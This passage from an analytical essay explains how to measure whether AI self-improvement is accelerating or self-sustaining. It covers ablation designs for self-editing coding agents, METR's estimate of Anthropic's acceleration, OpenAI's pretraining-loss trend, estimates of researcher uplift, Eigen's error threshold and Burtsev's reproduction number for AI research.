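| Repeated sampling | The first agent, starting from its own original code every time | The single best one |

Suppose the first agent scores 20% and, after equal spending, the arms reach 50%, 41%, 24% and 32% on tasks not used in the search.

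The full loop beats the fixed improver by 9 points. Both build on earlier changes and select by score, so the difference comes from later agents being better at making improvements. The fixed improver beats repeated sampling by another 9 points, which is the benefit of building on earlier changes. The full loop beats random acceptance by 26 points, which is the benefit of selection. Random acceptance still gains 4 points over the first agent, so the changes help a little on average even without selection.

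Parts of this test already exist. The DGM study compared the full loop with a fixed improver, though not at equal cost. Gideoni and colleagues used two baselines. One was repeated sampling. The other builds on a random selection of earlier working programs and keeps the best at the end, which is close to random acceptance. In their test of harness design for competition mathematics, repeated sampling did about as well as the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve.

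To keep the comparison fair, all four arms should discard agents that no longer work. The random arm should also pick its final agent at random, since picking the best would reintroduce selection. Every arm needs the same instructions, because hints can affect the results. When Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve expert hints on a geometry problem, it found a known result in all three runs, compared with one of three without hints.

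A comparison at equal compute has to count the compute used for testing and editing, and also the compute the finished agent uses on each task. An agent with a 40% chance of solving each task would solve 1 − 0.6<sup>3</sup> = 78% of them if it made three independent attempts and always recognised a correct one. That gain is useful, but a laboratory could get it by running the original agent three times, so the final agent in each arm should have the same compute per task.

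Each arm also needs repeated runs. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) counts a whole evolution run as one observation, because agents within a run descend from one another and so aren't independent. If runs vary as much as the DGM's did on Polyglot, then with three runs per arm, the difference between two arms has a standard error of about 1.9 points. That is small enough to detect a 9-point gap clearly, but not a 3-point one.

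Running all four arms three times would cost 12 × $22,000 = $264,000 at the price of the DGM's SWE-bench run. A cheaper benchmark makes the test practical. Evaluating a DGM agent on 60 tasks cost about $350 on SWE-bench and $5 on Polyglot, where the agent also used a cheaper model.

### Gains per generation

The final scores don't show whether an arm was still improving when it ended. To find out, researchers can divide the budget into equal slices, treat each slice as a generation, and record how much the score rises in each.

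Suppose that the gains are 8, 4, 2 and 1 points. Each is half the one before, so if the pattern continues, the total will approach

first gain / (1 − ratio) = 8 / (1 − 0.5) = 16

The run has already gained 15 points, so only about one more is left. If the gains are 8, 8, 8 and 8 instead, there is no sign of a ceiling yet. A third possibility is that gains shrink more slowly, with the *n*th equal to 8/*n*. These are the totals on a test with no maximum score:

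| Generations | Gains halve | Gains are 8/*n* | Gains stay at 8 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 15 | 16.7 | 32 |
| 8 | 15.9 | 21.7 | 64 |
| 20 | 16.0 | 28.8 | 160 |

If a self-improving agent gains 8 points in its first generation and half as much in each subsequent one, its total gain approaches a limit of 16 points. If it instead gains 8/*n* points in generation *n*, the total grows without limit. The two totals differ by less than 2 points after four generations, but later results can distinguish them, as with Lenski's bacteria. Over the next four generations, the total would rise by 0.9 points if gains halve and by 5.1 points if they follow 8/*n*.

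An agent that gains 8 points every generation isn't necessarily getting better at improving itself, because a fixed improver could also add 8 points each time. The steady gains are stronger evidence if the fixed improver's gains fall to 4, 2 and 1 over the same generations, because then better improvers are making up for the growing difficulty of the problem. The ratio between successive gains isn't the reproduction number, which includes only gains that earlier gains caused.

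### False plateaus and hidden ones

Scores on a saturated benchmark plateau even if the agent is still improving. An archive of earlier agents makes it easier to switch to a harder benchmark, because researchers can test those agents on the new tasks and redraw the whole curve.

Overfitting to the test tasks hides a plateau, because the score rises while ability stays flat. The DGM gained 24 points on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in its search but only 16.5 on the full benchmark. *CoEvoBench* guards against this with three sets of tasks. The model can study the first set in detail, sees only scores on the second, and never sees the third, which determines the final result. Qwen3.8-max, one of the weaker models, still often chose its final agent based on the agent's results on the training tasks.

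A graph of the best score so far can also hide a decline, because it never goes down. Chen and colleagues describe training runs on coding tasks in which the share of problems solved rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, even though the automatic check was reliable. A report should therefore show the latest agents' scores as well as the best score so far.

The score becomes harder to interpret if the evaluator changes too. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), agents and their evaluators evolve together, but each evaluator stays fixed for a period called an epoch. Scores can be compared within an epoch but not necessarily between epochs, so judging long-term progress still requires a fixed evaluator. The system beat a version of HGM on two coding benchmarks. In the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), the system's developers call the work preliminary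 and say longer searches are needed to see how far it can go.

Most of these agents are also limited by the frozen model inside them. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that returns must diminish if the set of changes an agent can reach stays fixed and quality has a maximum. An agent can avoid this only if that set keeps growing, for example because it writes a debugging tool that lets later versions check changes they couldn't check before. A plateau may therefore mean that a harness has got as much as it can out of one model, and a better model might restart progress.

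Changing the model partway through a run can hide a plateau, because the jump looks like self-improvement. Researchers can separate the two by testing old and new harnesses with old and new models, as the DGM's developers did on SWE-bench:

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---:|---:|
| First harness | 20.0% | 19.0% |
| Evolved harness | 50.0% | 59.5% |

The newer model did no better with the first harness, so the model alone can't explain the rise to 59.5%. It did gain more from the evolved harness, but that doesn't always happen. On Polyglot, the harness that evolved with o3-mini added only about one point to either Claude model's score.

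Letting the agent's weights change as well removes one limit, but the weights and harness then have to fit each other. In one *CoEvoBench* run, training helped the small agent solve five more tasks than the untrained model. GPT-6 Astra then revised the harness, and the same trained weights solved four fewer tasks than the untrained model. After retraining with the new harness, they solved four more. If researchers had tested each change separately, they might have rejected the new harness and concluded that the agent had reached its limit. In the longest run, which had 16 candidates, both late improvements came from revising the harness and then retraining the model to suit it.

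## Measuring acceleration and finding its cause

Researchers can't rerun Anthropic's last year without Claude the way they can rerun a self-editing agent with a fixed improver, so evidence on whether AI has sped up a whole company has to come from its past results. They choose a series of capability scores, set a baseline period, estimate how much faster the scores have risen since then, and check what else could have caused the change.

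### Choosing a series and a baseline

The series needs to cover several years on one scale. Few benchmarks stay useful that long, so Epoch AI combines many of them in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses all the scores together to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. This puts a model from 2023 and one from 2026 on the same scale even if they were tested on few of the same benchmarks.

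The simplest description of a speed-up is a line that bends once, at time *t*<sub>0</sub>:

score = *a* + *bt* + *c* × max(0, *t* − *t*<sub>0</sub>)

The score rises by *b* points a year before the bend and by *b* + *c* afterwards, so the acceleration is (*b* + *c*) / *b*. Other shapes are possible. Epoch AI fitted seven, including a straight line, a quadratic and an exponential, to four measures of AI capability. Three showed a speed-up, but the data weren't sufficient to determine its shape.

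A series that covers several companies can accelerate just because its make-up changes. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. Suppose one company's revenue starts at 100 and triples every year, while another's starts at 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 3.6-fold, then 4.8-fold, then 6.7-fold, although neither company's growth rate has changed. A series of the best AI scores can also accelerate this way when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

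### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The most thorough attempt so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined the company's data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Their main series was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR found that AECI had risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, up from about 15 a year between March 2024 and October 2025, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

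The interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

This assumption matters because recent models score near the top of many benchmarks. A common way to convert a test score *p* into a capability is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). On that scale, a rise from 90% to 95% counts as 0.75 and a rise from 50% to 55% as 0.20. On a scale that counts percentage points, the two improvements are equal. The choice of scale therefore affects how fast recent progress appears to be, and there is little data on very hard tasks to show which scale is right.

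Adding models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the later rise only corrects them. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the estimate from its models alone more reliable.

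The choice of baseline could bias the estimate in either direction. Progress across the industry had already sped up in April 2024, near the start of METR's baseline, so a baseline from earlier years might have given a larger ratio. But Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a period before late 2025, which makes the later rise look steeper.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They relied partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, including estimates of algorithmic progress, so outsiders can examine the case for 1.9 but not METR's main reasons for trusting it over 1.1. In August, Anthropic had publicly reported that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from a leading indicator in the private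 version of that report.

### What unreleased models add

A single jump in capability can look like a lasting speed-up. In this made-up example, a company's score rises by 15 points a year, but one unusually good model adds an extra 10 points in month 6:

| Month | Score |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 103.75 |
| 6 | 117.5 |
| 9 | 121.25 |
| 12 | 125 |

The underlying pace is still 15 points a year, but the best-fitting straight line rises by 27, which looks like a 1.8-fold acceleration. If the pace stays at 15, the score will be 140 after two years, whereas the fitted line predicts 154. The scores of later models can show which prediction is right, and a company has those models before the public does.

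At Anthropic, the possible jump is Claude Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone could support a one-off jump at Mythos, with the same pace of progress before and after it. The unreleased models make that much less plausible because they continue along the steeper trend. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

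In the LessWrong post *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a smaller speed-up, with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fitted quite well. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to allow time for Mythos to affect research, gave 1.69. dprkay suggests that the acceleration was nearer 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently.

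Unreleased models also need dates. METR used the day when most employees gained access to a model. The analyst has to date every model in a series the same way. Suppose staff get one model in January and the next a year later, but the analyst dates the older model by its public release in May. The gap shrinks from twelve months to eight, and progress appears 1.5 times as fast as it was.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

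Pretraining loss is a very different measure of progress. It is a base model's prediction error on text it hasn't seen. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of *p<sub>i</sub>*, the loss over *N* tokens is

loss = −(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p<sub>i</sub>*

This quantity is also called log-perplexity. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the losses of OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. From GPT-3.5 to that last model, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37% (e<sup>−0.99</sup>) to 47% (e<sup>−0.76</sup>).

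*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post for METR, fits a line with one bend to the losses of 13 models, all measured on the same test text from OpenAI's codebase. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown.

The sevenfold ratio is so high partly because the earlier decline was so slow. If loss had been falling by 0.044 per year before February, the same recent pace would be only a 3.5-fold acceleration. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that AI research at OpenAI became seven times as fast.

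The slow start also has a good explanation that doesn't involve AI. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI president Greg Brockman described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the ideas its staff had built up, and then used computing power it already had for several larger runs.

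Suppose research makes it possible to cut loss by 0.05 a year, but a company trains no better base model for two years and then uses three years' worth of ideas in one run. Loss stays flat for two years and falls by 0.15 in the third. A fitted line would show a sharp acceleration even though research progressed at a steady pace. To test this explanation, OpenAI could date the ideas that went into each model. If most of them came before 2026, the bend is weak evidence of how fast the company now does research.

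Loss also doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the 22-point difference came from reinforcement learning, which taught o3 to reason at length.

The reverse can happen too. OpenAI's loss has broken from its trend, but the ECI and METR's own capability index have not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis, from December, that models may differ in how well they use extra output tokens. A base model could then improve a lot while the finished model gains less from thinking for longer.

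### Separating computing power from algorithms

A model can improve because its developer used more computing power or better methods. OpenAI's chart doesn't separate the two, since it plots loss against dates. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute.

In a made-up example, a laboratory's old training method reaches a loss of 0.90 with 10<sup>25</sup> operations, 0.85 with 10<sup>26</sup> and 0.80 with 10<sup>27</sup>. A new method reaches 0.80 with 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The new model used 10 times as much computing power as the model that scored 0.90, and the new method cut the computing power needed to reach 0.80 by a factor of 10. This second factor is called a compute multiplier. Without the compute figures, a reader could attribute the whole fall from 0.90 to 0.80 to better research, or to a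 bigger budget.

Anthropic has provided some of this information. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve and wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and public estimates have typically been too high. So outsiders who attribute Claude's progress to ever larger training runs are probably overestimating how large those runs are.

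But computing power also affects how fast algorithms improve, because researchers need it to run experiments. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Faster algorithmic progress could therefore come from more experiments, more staff or better AI assistance.

Acceleration could also come from better data, which a company can buy. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public data sets from each of those years. Better data reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 12, and better models and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. These experiments used at most 10<sup>19</sup> operations, ten million times fewer than a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the proportions may be different at the frontier.

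### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

Each possible cause of an acceleration needs its own check:

| Possible cause | How to check it | What is known about Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Faster growth in training compute | Compare its growth before and after the bend | METR is confident that this is not the cause |
| Hiring | Compare growth in research staff | One researcher called it probably the biggest factor |
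| Moving resources from other work | Compare the budgets for capabilities and safety | Anthropic dropped METR's planned check |
| Better data | Train one model on the old data and one on the new | No public figures |
| Tuning to benchmarks | Use tests that the developers have never seen | METR's 1.4 estimate leaves this open |
| AI assistance | Give some teams a new model before others | METR's rough estimate is 80% of the current acceleration |

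The timing suggests that AI did not start the acceleration on its own. AECI began to rise faster in October 2025, but according to Anthropic's automation index, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI R&D as late as February 2026. Claude could already have been helping with much of the rest. METR thinks that other factors probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025 and that AI accounted for most of it by October 2026.

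The 80% is AI's share of the acceleration, not of all progress. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the extra speed is 0.9, and AI contributes 80% of that, or 0.72. Without AI, the company would be progressing at 1.9 − 0.72 = 1.18 times its old rate. AI therefore makes progress about 1.9 / 1.18 = 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. METR calls the 80% a guess, and Anthropic's staff disagree about AI's share.

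Giving a new model to randomly chosen teams a month early would come closest to a shadow run. It would miss part of the effect, because teams use each other's discoveries and a month may be too short for better research to show up in a trained model. But it would compare people doing similar work at the same time.

### Timing developers and asking staff

Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies what a researcher gets done. METR measured something close to it in early 2025 with a randomised trial. Experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks from their own projects, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. AI made them about 20% slower, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

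That result applies to the tools of early 2025. In a February progress report, METR (2026) wrote that newer data suggests AI now speeds developers up. But the trial has become unreliable, for reasons quoted in Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Tasks are also hard to time when a developer has several agents working at once.

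Those who did take part also held back some of their work. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Suppose a developer has five such tasks, plus five others that take 10 hours by hand or 8 with AI. All ten would take 150 hours by hand and 50 with AI, a threefold speed-up. If the developer submits only the last five, the measured speed-up is 50 / 40, or 1.25. This error can grow as AI becomes more useful.

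Surveys require fewer resources but are much less precise. METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report. It criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse questions, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. In April 2026, staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. By October, their average estimate for the best internal model was about twelve times, based on informal Slack polls where people voted with emoji. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

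The answers depend on what people think the question means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes several kinds of uplift:

- **Serial labour acceleration:** how much faster everyone would have to work, in everything they do, for the company to get the same benefit without AI.
- **Parallel labour acceleration:** how many times more staff the company would need instead. This number is usually higher, because ten people rarely achieve as much as one person who works ten times as fast.
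- **Current work acceleration:** how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. This counts work that nobody would have done by hand.

Suppose a researcher spends 40 hours on work that would take 160 hours by hand, so the current work acceleration is 4. But 100 of those 160 hours are for extra tools and charts that are only as useful as 10 hours of ordinary work. The researcher has done 60 + 10 = 70 hours' worth of research in 40 hours, an uplift of 1.75.

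Redwood Research guessed that the serial acceleration from Mythos Preview was about 1.55x, not 4x. It estimated that a true 4x acceleration would make overall AI progress 1.75 times as fast, a speedup Anthropic was not reporting at the time.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, reached a number between the two from an eightfold rise in the amount of code that Anthropic's engineers merge. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and code and other work are equally important, the uplift is 8<sup>0.5</sup> = 2.8. This result hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work, but it depends on the new code being as useful as the old. If AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, which is roughly what METR's early trial found, the uplift falls to (8 / 1.83)<sup>0.5</sup> = 2.1. If half the remaining code were also nearly worthless, the uplift would be about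 1.5. Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

Another approach is to work backwards from the pace of progress, as Ajeya Cotra does in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the Anthropic assessment, starts from the finding that the pace has doubled and concludes in three steps that AI has raised the value of research labour about tenfold.

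Algorithms are only one source of progress. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Let *v* be the speed-up in overall progress and *s* the share of ordinary progress that comes from algorithms. The speed-up in algorithmic progress is then

*m* = 1 + (*v* − 1) / *s*

With *v* = 2, *m* is 2.5 if algorithms provide two-thirds of progress and 3 if they provide half. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the doubling and AI's part in it.

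Labour, in turn, is only one source of algorithmic progress, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. If experiment compute stays on its old trend, then

labour uplift = *m*<sup>1/*β*</sup>

where *β* measures how much labour matters. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so *β* = 0.5 and the uplift is *m*<sup>2</sup>, or between 4 and 9.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A laboratory that makes faster progress also uses up easy ideas faster, so it needs more and more labour to maintain the new pace. This adjustment brings Cotra's estimate to about 10, close to the 12 in the staff polls.

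Every step depends on a number that nobody has measured well. Kaplan's account suggests that algorithms provide a large share of progress. If that share is 80%, *m* falls to 2.25 and the uplift to 5.1 before the last step. Redwood Research prefers *β* = 0.55 but considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible. With *m* = 2.5, the uplift is 21 if *β* is 0.3 and 3.7 if *β* is 0.7.

Experiment compute may not have stayed on trend either. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also give its researchers more compute for small experiments. If they have 1.5 times as much as the old trend predicts, the uplift required in Cotra's formula falls from 6.25 to 6.25 / 1.5, or about 4.2.

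The allowance for harder ideas depends on how long the acceleration has lasted. Suppose research effort normally has to double every year to keep progress steady. In three months at 2.5 times the usual speed, a laboratory makes 7.5 months' worth of progress, 4.5 more than usual. The 2.5-fold increase in effort must then be multiplied by a further 2<sup>4.5/12</sup>, or about 1.3, and the uplift becomes (2.5 × 1.3)<sup>2</sup>, or about 10.5. After six months it would be about 18. So Cotra's tenfold estimate is reasonable for a recent doubling, but too low if progress doubled a year ago and has continued at that pace.

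The starting figure matters at least as much as these assumptions. The table shows the uplift before any allowance for harder ideas, with algorithms providing two-thirds of progress:

| Starting point | Speed-up due to AI (*v*) | *m* | *β* | Labour uplift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Doubling, labour matters little | 2.00 | 2.50 | 0.30 | 21 |
| Doubling, Cotra's *β* | 2.00 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 6.3 |
| Doubling, Redwood Research's *β* | 2.00 | 2.50 | 0.55 | 5.3 |
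| METR's 1.9, with 80% due to AI | 1.72 | 2.08 | 0.55 | 3.8 |
| METR's 1.4, with 80% due to AI | 1.32 | 1.48 | 0.55 | 2.0 |

The case for a figure below ten is fairly strong. METR's central numbers imply an uplift of about 4, or about 5 with a three-month allowance for harder ideas. The staff polls add little support for ten. In April, the staff's figure was 2.6 times Redwood Research's guess. If the October polls were too high by the same factor, their figure of 12 would fall to 4.7. That correction relies on a guess, but it shows that the polls are compatible with either ten or a smaller figure.

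A fourfold uplift would still be very large. It would mean that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having every researcher think, type and hold meetings four times as fast.

### Instruments that run out

All of these estimates need tests that can still distinguish a good model from a better one. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is how long it takes skilled people. To estimate the horizon, METR gives a model tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to its success rate, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. On METR's original graph, the horizon doubled about every four months.

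The method stops working when a model can do most of the longest tasks, because the curve no longer crosses 50% within the data. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was "at least 16 hours". Suppose successive models have horizons of 8, 16, 32 and 128 hours, but the longest tasks take 16 hours. The results would be 8, 16, "at least 16" and "at least 16", so the graph couldn't show that the last model's horizon is four times the previous one's.

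Benchmark indices can become less informative more gradually. METR notes that the benchmarks in AECI are increasingly saturated, and Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic lowered its confidence in its own August assessment for a similar reason. When models solve nearly every question, differences in their scores depend on the few questions that remain. Some of those may be faulty, so the last few points can reflect mistakes in the test.

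*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents an updated set of evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the set includes much longer tasks, and that METR estimated how long people would take to complete them. The longer tasks extend the scale but add a new source of error. If METR's estimates are twice as long as people would need, the horizons on those tasks will also be twice as long, and switching to the new tasks will look like an acceleration. Running several older models on both sets of tasks can reveal such a shift.

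A test can also be too hard to measure progress. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. A model that is close to producing a useful design scores zero, the same as one that is far from it. To measure progress before the first success, METR could ask experts to compare pairs of designs without knowing which model wrote them, and include some older models' designs in every round.

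## Estimating whether improvement has become self-sustaining

A company's progress can double in speed without becoming self-sustaining. To be self-sustaining, it needs a reproduction number above one, meaning that each gain causes a larger one. Scientists who study the origin of life have used a similar threshold since the 1970s, and it takes only a few lines to derive.

### How long a replicator can be

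In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen asked how much information an early self-copying molecule could carry if its copies contained errors. Suppose a replicator is a string of *L* symbols and copies each one correctly with probability *q*. A copy is perfect only if every symbol is correct, which happens with probability *q<sup>L</sup>*. The replicator also makes *s* copies for every one that a competitor makes. While it is rare, its share of the population changes by a factor of *sq<sup>L</sup>* in each generation, so it persists only if

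*sq<sup>L</sup>* > 1, which means *L* < ln *s* / (−ln *q*)

With *s* = 10 and *q* = 0.99, the limit is 2.303 / 0.01005, or about 229 symbols. A replicator with 230 symbols dies out even though it makes ten times as many copies as its competitors. (The formula ignores the rare errors that recreate the original.)

Doubling the advantage *s* to 20 raises the limit only to 298, whereas cutting the error rate to a tenth (*q* = 0.999) raises it to 2,301. In AI research, closure corresponds to copying accuracy.

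### Self-copying programs from random code

Eigen's threshold applies to a replicator that already exists. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) studied how one could arise. They started with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes, in a simple language that lets programs rewrite themselves and each other. In every round, they joined the programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program, and split it again. Nothing rewarded copying, yet self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs.

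To detect these takeovers, the researchers devised a measure called high-order entropy:

high-order entropy = entropy of the individual bytes − compressed size per byte

Both terms are in bits. Random bytes have an entropy of 8 bits each and can't be compressed, so they score about 0. If the soup fills with copies of one program that uses 16 different bytes equally often, the entropy is 4 bits per byte, but a compressed file stores the program only once, so the score is close to 4. A sudden jump in the score therefore marks a takeover.

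Only 3 of 1,000 runs had a takeover within 128 rounds, so replicators were rarely present from the start. Even when the researchers planted a working replicator, it took over in only 22% of runs of that length. Mutation was not the main obstacle. If the default mutation rate of 0.024% applies to each byte, a 64-byte program escapes mutation in 98.5% of rounds, so these programs were far from Eigen's limit.

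A self-sustaining process can also be harder to start than to continue. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, no replicator arose from random code, but replicators that the researchers wrote by hand spread quickly. The shortest they could write was 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language. These lengths may be too long to arise by chance.

High-order entropy can't show when the first replicator appears. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a direct test that runs a program with random partners for five generations and checks whether at least 48 of its 64 bytes still match. The first replicator appeared after an average of 2.5 million interactions, or about 38 rounds of the original soup. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different variants of the language, but replicators probably existed long before most takeovers.

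The direct test also weakened the original study's conclusion that replicators arise mainly because programs interact. The soup produced about 5 million programs before a replicator appeared, while random sampling needed only 450,000 if half the bytes were instructions. Interaction was still necessary for replicators to spread. A measure of the whole system can thus miss the start of a self-sustaining process, and measures of AI progress may have the same weakness.

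### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a reproduction number for AI research from three quantities:

- Recursive gain, *a*, is how much a small rise in AI capability could raise research productivity.
- Closure, *χ*, is the fraction of that gain that survives evaluation, training and deployment and reaches the successor.
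- Hardening, *h*, is how quickly research becomes less productive as capability rises, because the remaining improvements are harder to find.

Burtsev uses *σ* for hardening, but economists use it for two other quantities discussed below, so this section uses a different letter for each of the three.

Imagine that a lucky discovery puts a laboratory slightly ahead of where it would otherwise be. If *v* is the laboratory's speed of progress, hardening shrinks the lead at a rate of *vh*, so the lead lasts for an average time of 1 / (*vh*). Meanwhile, the better AI produces new gains at a rate of *vχa*. The total new gain per unit of lead is the rate multiplied by the time:

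reproduction number = *vχa* × 1 / (*vh*) = *χa* / *h*

Epidemiologists calculate the spread of a disease in the same way, by multiplying the number of people a patient infects each day by the number of days the patient is infectious.

In Burtsev's main example, capability *x* starts at 0 and has a limit of 1. Hardening is 2 / (1 − *x*), so research gets harder without bound as capability nears the limit. Closure is 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−10*x*</sup>), which starts at a half and approaches one. With a recursive gain of 3, the formulas give these values:

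| Capability | Closure | Closure × gain | Hardening | Reproduction number |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 0.750 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 2.19 | 2.22 | 0.987 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 2.64 | 2.50 | 1.057 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 2.98 | 4.00 | 0.745 |

Self-amplification begins at a capability of about 0.11, when closure has improved enough, and ends at about 0.30, when research has become too hard. It could start again if a new approach to AI raised the limit. If the limit rose from 1 to 1.5 when capability was 0.5, hardening would fall from 4 to 2 and the reproduction number would double to 1.49.

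These numbers only illustrate how the model behaves. Burtsev acknowledges that no direct measurements exist for the recursive gain, the closure curve or the hardening curve. The finite limit is also an assumption, and it guarantees that self-amplification eventually ends.

### Fast progress and slow amplification

The speed *v* cancels out of the reproduction number. If doubling a laboratory's staff and computing power doubles its speed, its leads produce new gains twice as fast but also fade twice as fast. The doubled pace that METR measured at Anthropic is therefore compatible with a reproduction number above or below one.

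Feedback can also speed up progress a great deal without becoming self-amplifying. With a recursive gain of 0.5, Burtsev's number stays below one throughout, but capability still reaches 0.8, the level Burtsev assigns to superintelligence, after 74 years instead of 96. The absolute times mean little, because they depend on a baseline Burtsev took from surveys of experts.

Self-amplification can also go unnoticed. In the example with a gain of 3, it lasts for about five years, but research speed rises by less than 2% in that time, ignoring the delay before a gain returns. A graph of capability would therefore look almost straight.

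That delay also limits how fast gains can amplify, because each system must exist before it can help build the next. A gain can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each development cycle. If a cycle takes half a year, doubling a gain takes at least six months with a reproduction number of 2, but about six years with a number of 1.06. Extra staff and computing power can't overcome this limit unless they shorten the cycle.

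### Amplification across laboratories

Laboratories also learn from each other, through publications, shared software and staff who change jobs. Suppose that each gain at one of two laboratories leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large at the same laboratory and 0.4 times as large at the other. Each laboratory's gains would shrink every cycle if it learned only from itself, but the two together have a reproduction number of 1.1. If both start with a gain of 1, each has a gain of 1.1 in the next cycle (0.7 from its own gain and 0.4 from the other's) and 1.21 in the one after.

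Burtsev writes these numbers as a matrix and takes its largest eigenvalue, the factor by which the whole pattern of gains eventually grows in each cycle:

| | From laboratory A | From laboratory B |
|---|---:|---:|
| **To laboratory A** | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| **To laboratory B** | 0.4 | 0.7 |

When two laboratories have the same internal number, the eigenvalue is that number plus the square root of the product of the two transfers. Here it is 0.7 + √(0.4 × 0.4) = 1.1. If the transfers were 0.8 in one direction and 0.05 in the other, the eigenvalue would be only 0.7 + √(0.8 × 0.05) = 0.9, even though the total transfer would be larger. If one laboratory shared nothing, the eigenvalue would be 0.7, because the gains it received from the other laboratory would not return to their source.

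An audit of a single company could therefore find a number well below one even if the number for the industry as a whole is above one. Burtsev's transfers are hypothetical, like the ones above, so nobody knows whether the industry is close to that point.

### Returns to research effort

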